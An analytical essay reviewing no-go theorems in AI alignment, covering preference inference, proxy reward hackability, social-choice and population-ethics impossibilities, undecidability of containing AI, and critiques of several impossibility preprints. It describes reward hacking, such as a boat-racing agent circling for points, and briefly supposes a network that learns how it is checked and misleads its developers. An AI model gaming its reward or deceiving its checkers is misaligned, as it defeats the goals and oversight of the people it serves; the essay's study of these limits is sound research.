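Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually deal with it by preferring the simplest. Most of the paper is about why this doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of the woman's behaviour yields her policy when the planner is run on the reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than a bare description of the policy. But some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that description:

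- She wants nothing and acts by rote.
- She wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she does, and is perfectly rational.
- She hates, at each moment, exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option.

Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image. If "she likes tea and chooses fairly well" fits, so does "she dislikes tea to the same degree and chooses fairly badly", and a program needs only two extra minus signs to turn one into the other. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

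The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character. The results hold only for languages that can briefly express operations like flipping a sign, as ordinary ones can. Also, Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that human biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, change how much people will pay for things, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and thousands of years of study haven't produced a simple recipe. This is good evidence for the conjecture but not a proof. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation is still about as complex as its mirror image.

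The theorem therefore rules out any method that relies only on behaviour and a general preference for simple explanations, but not one that also assumes something about people, such as that they usually choose what they like or that their mistakes are mostly small. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they involve a judgement about what counts as choosing well. They write that their result is "no reason for despair". People routinely work out each other's wishes and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. A host who assumes that guests mostly drink what they like can learn from one breakfast that a guest prefers tea, though he will sometimes be wrong, for example if the guest's doctor has forbidden coffee.

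Asking the woman what she likes doesn't fully avoid the theorem, because her answer is also behaviour and the machine has to assume she means it. But that assumption is mild, and few people who want to build useful machines would reject it.

In *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, Armstrong describes an objection by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, and Russell said it would be ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and blundered into winning. Armstrong agrees, but because of the circumstances rather than the moves. Kasparov was the world champion, playing in public for a great deal of money. If he played his young daughter for Monopoly money, he might well not try his hardest. Somebody has to tell a machine learning his preferences how these occasions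 differ, and Armstrong suggests that language models have picked this up from human writing.

According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Armstrong later planned to collect "partial preferences", which are simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to the person's own picture of the situation. He would then sort them into levels, with preferences about preferences higher up, and combine them from the top down into a utility function. This is only a programme, but he wouldn't have started it if he thought his theorem made it hopeless.

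### A simpler goal that can be hacked

A designer who knows exactly what he wants may still have to give the machine a simpler goal. For example, a program trained to score points in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy, a stand-in for the true reward, can lead a machine astray in this way. They call a proxy hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

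Here is a small example, which isn't theirs. A machine has three options:

| Option | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1.9 |
| Third | 2 | 2 |

The proxy reward for the second option is too high, but the options rank in the same order in both columns. If the machine can only pick one of the three, any change that raises the proxy reward also raises the true reward, so the proxy can't be hacked.

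The proxy becomes hackable if the machine can choose by lottery. A lottery that picks the third option 60% of the time and the first 40% of the time averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in both true value and proxy value. The second option has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 1.9. The lottery is better than the second option, but the proxy ranks it well below.

In truth, the second option is worth the same as a lottery with a 50% chance of the third option and otherwise the first. By the proxy, it is worth the same as a lottery with a 95% chance of the third option. Every lottery in between is better than the second option in truth but worse by the proxy. The designer can close this gap only by putting the second option exactly halfway up the scale, as in 0, 1, 2 or 0, 5, 10. But then the proxy agrees with the true reward about every lottery, so he hasn't simplified anything.

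Skalse and colleagues prove this for any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a machine can use any policy, a proxy that can't be hacked either ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help. In the example, picking the third option 60% of the time and the second 40% scores 1.96 on the proxy but only 1.6 on the true reward. Picking the third 97.5% of the time and the first 2.5% scores 1.95 on both. Both policies are within 0.05 of the best possible proxy score, but the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

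The result depends on which policies the machine may use. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if there are only finitely many policies, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward, and it may be simpler. In one of their examples, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If he rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy can't be hacked. If he rewards it only for the attic, the proxy can be hacked, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

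That robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can choose at random, the proxy is no longer safe. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. This is worth 1.9 to the owner but scores only 0.9 on the proxy. A robot that cleans only the attic scores higher on the proxy, though it is worth only 1 to the owner.

Machine-learning systems often choose partly by chance, and training adjusts their behaviour in small steps, so the first theorem describes them better than the second. But training doesn't try every policy, and Skalse and colleagues say that their definition of hackability is "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy for dishwashing as hackable if some policy would wash fewer dishes but solve climate change, even though no dishwasher would find that policy. They add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the three-option example,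 a machine that maximised the proxy perfectly would pick the third option, which also has the highest true value. A machine that optimised less thoroughly might pick the second, which gives 95% of the proxy reward but only half of the true value.

Reward hacking has occurred in experiments often enough to take seriously. In tests by Alexander Pan and colleagues, cited by Skalse and colleagues, training on a flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then collapsed. But Skalse and colleagues observed in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid hacking in practice.

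Other writers define "hackable" more narrowly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition from Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy picks each of the three options a third of the time, it earns 1, and the policy that maximises the proxy earns 2, so the proxy isn't hackable. The paper includes a proof that the rewards its method repairs aren't hackable in this sense. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, but someone who read only the two abstracts might think it did.

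Skalse and colleagues conclude that a designer can't, in their sense, reward a machine for a narrow task without giving it some reason to act against human values in general. The narrow reward is a proxy for the broad one, and they say it will "invariably" be hackable. They suggest either encoding broad human values, which they think may be intractable, or relying less on reward. Developers could train machines by imitation, limit how hard they optimise, or check the finished policy before using it. So the theorem is a reason not to give a simplified reward to an unrestricted optimiser. It doesn't show that a machine with a simplified reward must turn out badly, or that nobody can write down the true reward.

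### Three people and one dinner

A machine that knew exactly what each person wanted would still have to decide what to do when they disagreed. The best-known theorem here is Kenneth Arrow's, from 1950. It is about methods that turn the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, into a single group ranking. Arrow proved that no method can meet all of these conditions:

1. It works whatever rankings people have.
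2. If everybody ranks X above Y, so does the group.
3. The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
4. Nobody is a dictator, whose ranking always becomes the group's.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat are choosing dinner. Ann ranks curry above pizza above fish, Bob ranks pizza above fish above curry, and Cat ranks fish above curry above pizza. Two of the three prefer curry to pizza, two prefer pizza to fish, and two prefer fish to curry, so majority voting gives no consistent group ranking. By Arrow's theorem, every other method of combining individual rankings of three or more options also violates at least one of the theorem's conditions.

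The usual way to avoid the impossibility is to collect more than rankings. Suppose Ann scores curry 10, pizza 8 and fish 0, Bob scores them 0, 10 and 3, and Cat scores them 9, 4 and 10. The totals are 19 for curry, 22 for pizza and 13 for fish, so they order pizza. This assumes that a 10 from Ann means as much as a 10 from Bob, which is disputable, but people often make such comparisons. Another way is to drop the first condition. If the three disagreed only about how hot the curry should be, and each liked it less the further it was from their ideal, majority voting would choose the middle person's ideal.

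In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) discusses Arrow's theorem only briefly because he thinks its constraints may not apply to AI systems. He mentions two constraints, that people's preferences can't be compared and that voters need a reason to be honest. The second is a slip, because Arrow's theorem assumes nothing about honesty. Honesty is the subject of a later theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite.

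Many AI systems don't need a group ranking. A research brief by IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, distinguishes preferences, instructions, interests and values as targets for alignment. An assistant that follows one user's instructions, for example, doesn't have to rank everybody's wishes.

But its makers may have pooled many people's judgements to train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they would rate highly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three things a rater might be doing, and Arrow's conditions don't suit them all. If the raters are standing in for the designers, a disagreement means that some of them have misjudged what the designers want. If they are giving evidence about some fact, a developer can trust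 the most reliable rater, as a doctor trusts the best test, and we wouldn't call that a dictatorship. There is little reason to insist on the fourth condition unless the raters have authority, as voters do.

### Populations that nobody can rank

Eckersley worries more about choices that affect who will exist and how well they will live. He has in mind both hospital systems that allocate money and doctors' time and hypothetical superintelligences. In such cases, even one person's intuitions can conflict. He takes two impossibility theorems from the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, and made-up numbers can illustrate the simpler one. In this example, a life that is neither good nor bad has a welfare of 0, and the starting population is a million people at 100.

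1. Raise the million to 101 and add an enormous number of people at 1. Nobody has lost anything and the new lives are worth living, so the result is no worse than before.
2. Level everyone to 2. If the added group is large enough, this is at least as good, because a few people lose a lot while vast numbers gain and inequality disappears.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better.
4. Compare this with the original million at 100. Most people feel that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living, and this million can stand for it.

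The original population is therefore better than itself, which is absurd. No ranking of all possible populations can be consistent with all four judgements, whoever or whatever does the ranking.

The theorem applies equally to governments and moral philosophers, so it doesn't show that a machine would understand human values worse than a human would. If people hold all four judgements, their values don't form a complete ranking, and a machine that copied those values faithfully wouldn't have a complete ranking either.

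Eckersley considers five responses. One is that today's systems make decisions too small to matter, but he thinks small decisions can violate the same principles. Another is to let the machine learn from human feedback, but if it learns a complete ranking, that ranking will violate at least one of the four judgements, however good the teachers are. A clever trade-off between total and average welfare doesn't escape the theorem either. One could also give up a judgement, as some philosophers do when they reject the fourth judgement and accept what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population of barely worthwhile lives is better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that into a machine while people disagree so much about it.

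His own answer is to make the machine uncertain, and he proves two theorems about this. The first is that if the machine may leave some comparisons open, it must leave at least two open. If it accepted the first three steps above, they would imply that the large population is better than the original, so it couldn't leave only the fourth comparison open. The second theorem is for a machine that assigns probabilities to the possible rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the chances of violation add up to at least 100%, and at least one judgement must have a chance of 25% or more of being violated. With n judgements in the circle, that minimum is 1/n.

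These theorems quantify uncertainty but don't specify what the machine should do when it is uncertain. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, though he admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is also a choice, and may violate one of the judgements.

The subtitle of Eckersley's paper, "or why your AGI should not have a utility function", goes beyond what he proves. A designer who accepts violating one of the four judgements can still give a machine a utility function over populations, and Eckersley's case against doing so rests on moral disagreement. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents certain of open-ended goals will nearly always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of goals.

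### Whether GPT-4 specified human values

The most familiar picture of misspecified values, a genie that grants wishes too literally, did not come from any of these theorems. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for his mother to be further from a burning building, but the wish leaves out that he also wants her alive and unburnt. The 2017 technical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described writing out the operators' intentions by hand, in a form a machine could read, as "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". The same passage proposes that machines learn human intentions instead, just as they learn to recognise cats even though nobody can write a rule for doing so.

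Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) separated two tasks. One is to produce a function, in a form people can inspect, that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. The other is to get a powerful AI to care about that function. Barnett argued that people at MIRI had once expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had made the first look much easier. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to most moral questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a similar model whether an outcome was good, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that the first task was completely solved.

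Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict human judgements. He said the difficulty was getting human values into what an AI wants, and that learning to predict those values was no more progress on this than better ball bearings would be towards a perpetual motion machine. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, added that the hard part had always been singling out things that stay good when something very powerful pursues them, not knowing what to do when a woman in labour has a flat tyre. Barnett answered that he had already distinguished understanding human values from caring about them, and that Yudkowsky was arguing against a claim he had not made.

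They were partly arguing about who had said what years earlier, and Barnett had a point there. He quotes Soares writing in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", and Rob Bensinger, another of MIRI's writers, conceding that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early. One LessWrong reviewer of Barnett's post went further, recalling that in 2007 "we thought" safely extracting approximate human values would be impossible, because only a superintelligence could do it and a superintelligence would kill everyone. That claim of impossibility depended on a forecast about the order in which AI would gain abilities, and the forecast was wrong. A year after the post, Barnett hadn't changed his mind, though he regretted that his careless wording had led people to misread it.

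The theorems help to show what GPT-4 did and didn't change. It probably supplied the ingredient that Armstrong and Mindermann had found missing, since a model trained on human writing can infer that people who drink tea every day usually like it. But as one of Barnett's commenters pointed out, if a developer used the model's verdicts to reward another machine, those verdicts would be a proxy. Unless they matched the true reward exactly, some policies would score higher on the verdicts but lower on the true reward, for instance by producing bad plans that the model rates highly. Good answers to people's ordinary questions don't show how the model would perform when another machine is searching for questions it gets wrong. Barnett could fairly reply that a reward that can be hacked won't necessarily be hacked, and that requiring perfect agreement would disqualify every human judge too.

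Barnett also disputes how much depends on getting an AI's goals right. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects AIs with unaligned goals to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade with people, and thinks they might well benefit humans on balance. If so, a failure of value specification would be much less dangerous than Yudkowsky believes. But this is a forecast about politics and economics, and the theorems are not evidence for or against it.

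By late 2025 some of the argument had moved on to how closely an AI's motives need to match human ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* compares AI motives to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but may still be reliable enough to use, even on unfamiliar pictures. It is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with strange motives might behave safely, but says that relying on this with smarter-than-human systems would be extremely dangerous.

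*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a LessWrong post, takes a more triumphant view. It argues that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which was impossible ten years ago, and it treats discussion of AI risk from before about 2022 as belonging to an earlier era. That is fair to the genie stories, since machines now usually grasp what people mean by a wish, which some said no machine would ever do. But the theorems remain true. The title also overstates the case, as the pessimists do in the opposite direction. Success at conveying intentions in many ordinary cases is strong evidence that the task is feasible in those cases, but "proven tractable" suggests that somebody has shown that it can be done for alignment as a whole, including making a machine care about what people want.

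## Checking which systems a theorem covers: undecidability and worst-case hardness

A correct and relevant theorem can still cover a different range of systems from the one in dispute. The next step is to check how it combines words such as "every" and "some", which logicians call quantifiers. No key opens every lock, but it doesn't follow that there is a lock no key opens. Similarly, "no method can check every AI system" doesn't imply that there is a system no method can check, let alone that the system somebody is about to build is one.

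The distinction matters most for theorems about what computers can and can't work out, on which both Yampolskiy and Großmann rely.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. Such a procedure would be useful for settling questions like Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A program could check these numbers in order and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes, so it would stop if and only if the conjecture is false.

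Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Suppose somebody had one, called H. A programmer could then write a program, C, that contains a copy of H and uses it to predict whether C will stop. C runs for ever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run for ever, so H is wrong about C either way. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up his own book and does the opposite.

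The halting problem is therefore undecidable, which means that no single procedure answers it correctly for every program and input. Whether one particular program halts on one particular input is always decidable, because the answer is either yes or no, so either the procedure "always answer yes" or the procedure "always answer no" is correct. We may not know which one, but sometimes it is easy to tell. For example, H is wrong about C, but anyone who has seen H's prediction knows that C will do the opposite.

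Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result about stopping to nearly everything else that programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, such as printing the letter X at some point, no procedure can tell for every program whether it has that behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether a program is longer than a hundred lines, which anyone can check by counting.

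### A program that waits before doing harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to dangerous machines. They imagine a perfect guard that lets a program run if it won't harm people and blocks it if it will. Blocking everything doesn't count, because that would also stop harmless programs. The guard therefore needs a procedure that decides whether a given program will do harm on a given input.

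No procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will do harm. Given any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation, where T can't hurt anybody, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T stops, so a procedure that could always detect harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The undecidability result covers arbitrary programs, but a superintelligence would be one particular program. Alfonseca and his colleagues deal with this by assuming that a superintelligence could simulate any other program, that its input could include any program, and that it has at least one harmful action available. A single program that can run whatever program it receives has infinitely many possible inputs, and no procedure can determine for all of them whether it will cause harm. Pointing out that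 a superintelligence is one specific program therefore isn't enough to show that the theorem doesn't apply to it.

But the assumption is only about what the machine could do, while the proof needs a machine that actually runs any program it receives and does harm if that program stops. An ordinary laptop can run any program, within the limits of its memory, and so can a patient person with pencil and paper, as Turing observed. That ability doesn't by itself make it impossible to tell whether the person will do harm when a calculation ends. A machine that could simulate every program but never let the results trigger anything harmful would be safe on every input, and its designers might be able to prove it.

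The next month, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The simplest example in it is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. Rice's theorem applies to programs in general, but we can tell what this one does by reading it. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The Centre also points out that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary.

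CSER's reply goes slightly too far in claiming that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. The Goldbach program is only a few lines long and nobody can yet say whether it stops, although nobody has proved that it is unpredictable in principle. CSER is more convincing when it concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and that this is a serious source of risk.

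Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They state that we can predict some programs despite the halting problem, and that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. They argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. This may be true, but it is a judgement about which machines would be useful and doesn't follow from the theorem.

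"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" argues that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived, because Rice's theorem applies to the property of displaying superintelligence. But the theorem only rules out a test that works on every possible program, and people don't need one to recognize a particular superintelligence. They would notice if a machine cured several cancers and won every argument about how it had done so.

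Much of this detail was lost as the result spread. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, correctly states that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would do harm, but its headline extends this to all control of all such machines. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider concludes from the undecidability proof and similar results that containment is "fundamentally unsolvable". But Haider defines containment as complete prediction and safety in every possible scenario, and recommends managing the risk instead, so the argument is milder than the title. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further, claiming that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour. Gödel's and Turing's theorems show that such a system could run computations that no general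 procedure predicts, but not that it will run them.

### Twenty sensors

Suppose a machine controls the barrier at a level crossing. It has 20 sensors, each either on or off, and it must never raise the barrier when a train is near. Its output depends only on the current readings, so an engineer can run it on all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations and look for a mistake. At a thousand a second, this takes about 17 and a half minutes. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the engineer is checking one machine with a finite number of inputs.

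If the machine also has a 10-bit memory, the engineer has to check every combination of reading and memory contents. There are 2³⁰ of these, or about 1.07 billion, and checking them takes just over 12 days at the same speed. If none of them leads to a mistake, the machine will never make one, however long it runs.

Melo and colleagues use the same kind of exhaustive check to show that alignment is decidable for some systems. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of fixed size, so it always stops. If the input has L bits, someone can in principle check all 2ᴸ cases. This quickly becomes infeasible as L grows, since 300 bits give more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe.

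They also propose a simpler method, which relies on a "judge", a program that decides whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. The system runs the network, passes the output to the judge, and substitutes a harmless standard output if the judge rejects it. The combined system is then aligned on every input, by the judge's standard, whatever the network does. It runs more slowly and sometimes gives a useless answer. Writing the judge remains a problem of value specification.

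The preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) also deals with AI agents, which run a model repeatedly in a loop. The loop may never stop, even though each run of the model does. The preprint suggests adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. It also suggests keeping the number of cases to about 2⁸⁰ rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion cases a second would need about two weeks for 2⁸⁰. There should also be no more than about 32 final states, according to the preprint, so that human specialists can examine each one.

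The word "resolve" in the published title could mislead. As Melo and colleagues say, making a system halt makes its alignment decidable but doesn't make it aligned. Halting isn't always enough for decidability either. For example, a program could read a number n, run another program T for n steps, and do harm if T has stopped by then. It would finish for every n, but some n leads to harm only if T eventually stops, and no procedure can determine that for every T. Designers also need a limit on the input or on the total number of steps, which the counter provides.

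In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that someone can verify one fixed finite system, though perhaps very slowly. But he argues that an advanced AI might rewrite itself, so people need a guarantee that covers whatever it becomes. He cites Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. He also uses Rice's theorem to prove that no procedure can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether it will still be safe after its next modification.

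He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This doesn't follow, because the theorem covers self-modifying systems as a class and doesn't show that each one is impossible to certify. For example, a program that rewrites itself every night to alternate between printing "hello" and "good morning" never stops changing, but it is plainly safe.

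A more useful design would accept a modification only if it came with a proof that the new version was safe. A simple program can check a proof even if finding it took great intelligence, so the checker need not be as capable as the system it supervises. Gumbau Mezquita counts such designs as a sacrifice of generality. He is right that they have a drawback, since the system would have to reject good modifications that nobody could prove safe. That is a reason to expect safe self-improvement to be slower, perhaps much slower, than unsafe self-improvement.

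### Hard to check in the worst case

A computer may be unable to answer even a decidable question in any reasonable time. The second of the five "pillars of impossibility" in *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) concerns this kind of difficulty.

The proof uses logical formulas whose variables are either true or false. A tautology is a formula that is true whatever the values of its variables, such as "it is raining or it isn't". For any formula, Yao describes a system with one on-off input for each variable, which behaves safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on inputs that make it false. The system is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is a tautology, so anyone who could quickly check every such system for safety could quickly recognise every tautology.

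Computer scientists call this problem coNP-complete. One bad input is enough to prove that a formula isn't a tautology, but nobody knows a method that quickly confirms in every case that no bad input exists. Most researchers believe there is no such method, though nobody has proved this. The theorem is a worst-case result, because it covers the hardest formulas that anyone could build into a system. It doesn't apply to the level crossing on its own, which an engineer can check in a few hours.

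The proof allows the checker to tolerate a small error rate, provided it is below one in 2ᵐ for a system with m inputs. That limit shrinks as the system grows, so the theorem covers a tolerance of one failure in a billion only for systems with 29 inputs or fewer. Those systems have at most 536,870,912 cases, and a computer can check them all. Yao is therefore wrong to claim that for complex systems the standard people would demand, such as one failure in a billion, "falls squarely within this intractable region". It may also be hard to decide exactly whether a larger system fails more than once in a billion times, but this proof doesn't show it.

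The first pillar is that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible neural networks of a given design, meaning that a network picked at random would have no chance of being safe. Yao measures how far a network is from unsafe behaviour, states that this margin varies continuously with the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and claims that some tiny change to the weights always uses the margin up. These steps conflict, because if the margin is larger than necessary and varies continuously, all sufficiently small changes leave the network safe, just as a walker two metres from a cliff edge can shift his feet a little without falling off. Yao also reports an experiment in which 186 of 50,000 simple random policies (0.372%) met a safety threshold. Safe policies were therefore rare, but there would have been none if they had measure zero.

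Even if safe systems really were rare, that wouldn't prove much about whether people can build one. In another theorem, Yao assumes that exactly one of a system's possible behaviours is safe, and shows that the safe share is 1 in 65,536 with four on-off inputs and shrinks very fast as inputs are added. By the same count, almost no possible machine multiplies correctly, but people still make calculators because they design them instead of picking machines at random.

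Großmann also cites Ayushi Agarwal's *No certificate for alignment* (2026). Its subtitle mentions both "two independent impossibilities" and "the Pareto frontier of achievable safety guarantees", meaning the set of best available trade-offs. This suggests that some guarantees are achievable, so anyone who cites the paper as a general impossibility result should say which guarantee it excludes and for which systems.

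The papers by Agarwal, Gumbau Mezquita and Yao are unreviewed preprints, while Alfonseca's paper and the later version of Melo's appeared in journals. Peer review misses plenty of mistakes, but readers of a preprint with five impossibility proofs have to look for mistakes themselves.

### From a theorem to the end of a research field

A second preprint makes a good test, because it goes all the way from a theorem about neural networks to a list of research programmes it claims to eliminate. Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, starts from the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, there is a neural network that comes as close to it as anyone likes. The main argument then has four steps:

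1. Almost every smooth function is full of "catastrophes", places where its behaviour changes sharply.
2. Real tasks require such functions, as shown by adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered imperceptibly to make a network go badly wrong.
3. Neural networks can approximate any continuous function, including catastrophic ones.
4. Therefore any useful network "must exhibit dense catastrophic failures".

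The third step supports only a claim about what can happen. A typewriter can produce any sentence, including a libel, but it doesn't follow that every useful typewriter has been used to write one. Similarly, the universal approximation theorem is about a whole family of networks. Once trained, a particular network computes one function, and the question is whether that function is dangerous.

The first step relies on a theorem by Hassler Whitney that doesn't support it. Whitney showed that a typical smooth map from one plane to another has folds only along certain curves and cusps only at isolated points, so nearly all of the plane has neither.

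The argument therefore depends on the second step. Adversarial examples are a real and persistent weakness of today's networks, but they show that the networks are unstable, whereas Yao's argument requires the task itself to be unstable. People give the same answer before and after an alteration too small for them to see, so they already perform the task without that instability, and the task doesn't require it.

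Yao also uses "catastrophe" in a technical sense that has little to do with harm. In the most common kind of network, it includes any place where the slope of the output changes, as the slope of |x| does at zero. For a small network with 100 neurons and two inputs, Yao calculates that over 40% of possible inputs are "catastrophically unstable", which means only that they are close to such a place. Yao then calculates that the greatest complexity a safe network can have is about 0.000028, which rules out even a network with a single neuron. On the same scale, GPT-4 has a complexity of about a trillion.

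A network of any size whose weights are all zero gives the same output every time, so its behaviour never changes sharply. It is the counterpart of the program that prints "I am not dangerous", and it is a counterexample to any claim that all sufficiently large networks are unstable. It isn't useful, but the level-crossing controller could be a neural network too, and the engineer could still check all 1,048,576 cases.

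Yao then draws seven corollaries, most of them by the same argument. Anything that could reliably find a network's catastrophes would have to be a universal approximator, so by the main theorem it would have catastrophes of its own and nobody could rely on it. On this basis the paper dismisses automated safety checks, AI-assisted alignment research and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks). It also dismisses "constitutional" training, in which a model learns to follow written principles, and debate, in which AIs argue in front of a judge.

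This argument would fail even if the main theorem were true. A detector needs to work on the system it is checking, and only one meant for every possible network would have to handle arbitrarily complicated functions. A detector that some inputs would fool can still be useful, just as a smoke alarm that goes off when somebody burns toast is still worth having. Interpretability researchers could learn a great deal about a network without understanding it completely.

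According to one corollary, anyone who looks for a loophole in the results must be able to reason about very complicated objects, and so "inherits" the same limits. If that were a good reason to distrust an objection, it would be an equally good reason to distrust the original proof.

Yao also asks why neural networks work if nearly every input is near a catastrophe, and answers that the inputs they usually receive are a small and special part of all possible inputs. That is sensible, but it means that the share of all possible inputs near a catastrophe is a poor guide to how often a network will fail in use. It also suggests that safety researchers could work on keeping a system among the inputs where it behaves well.

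### Systems that nobody designed to be checkable

CSER's reply is most convincing about software that engineers write with care. Developers of a modern neural network instead adjust its weights, often billions of them, until its outputs score well, mostly without trying to make the result easy to check. A trained network may therefore be more like an arbitrary program than like the software that schedules trains, and theorems about arbitrary programs may describe it better than CSER allows. Melo and his colleagues partly agree. They recommend building guarantees into a system from the start because aligning an arbitrary model afterwards is so hard.

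Checking such systems on every possible input is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 words.

Pessimists can also defend the focus on the worst case. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that ordinary AI research shows what a system can do on average, whereas alignment research has to show what nobody can make a system do. On this view, a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases where the system failed. Yao adds that a capable system with the wrong goals would search for the rare situations its designers had overlooked. Programmers use sorting methods that are slow in the worst case, because that case rarely occurs, but an intelligent opponent could make it occur.

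This is the best argument in either of Yao's papers, and it weakens the optimist's usual answer. But a trained network is arbitrary in the sense that nobody designed it to be checkable, whereas the proofs rely on programs that are arbitrary in a stronger sense, including ones built to defeat the checker. Turing's program C contains a copy of the procedure it contradicts, and Yao's hard cases have a difficult formula built into them. Ordinary training isn't meant to produce programs like these.

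A network could come to resemble C if it understood how its developers were checking it and tried to mislead them. That is a reasonable worry, but the theorem doesn't show that any network will try, so the pessimist needs separate evidence that one would. C also has to run the checker on itself. A system with only an hour of computing time can't finish a check that takes a year, so it can't find out the result and do the opposite, though a check that slow would be of limited use.

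Only one of these arguments is specifically about trained networks. Yao cites measurements showing that the output of a well-trained network is extremely sensitive to some changes in its weights and hardly sensitive to others. Yao puts the ratio between the most and least sensitive directions at a million to a hundred million, and claims this guarantees that small changes in the input will cause large changes in behaviour. But the measurements are about changes to the weights, which stay the same when a released model receives a new input. A network could be very sensitive to changes in its weights and still respond steadily to small changes in what people ask it.

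## Checking whether an impossibility survives a weaker requirement

A theorem can apply to the right system and still rule out only a perfect solution. Wantzel's theorem, for example, rules out exact trisection but not a very close approximation. It is therefore worth weakening each requirement a little, to see whether the impossibility remains, before drawing conclusions from a no-go theorem. In the weaker version, called a relaxation, "always" might become "almost always", or "exactly" might become "as nearly as you like".

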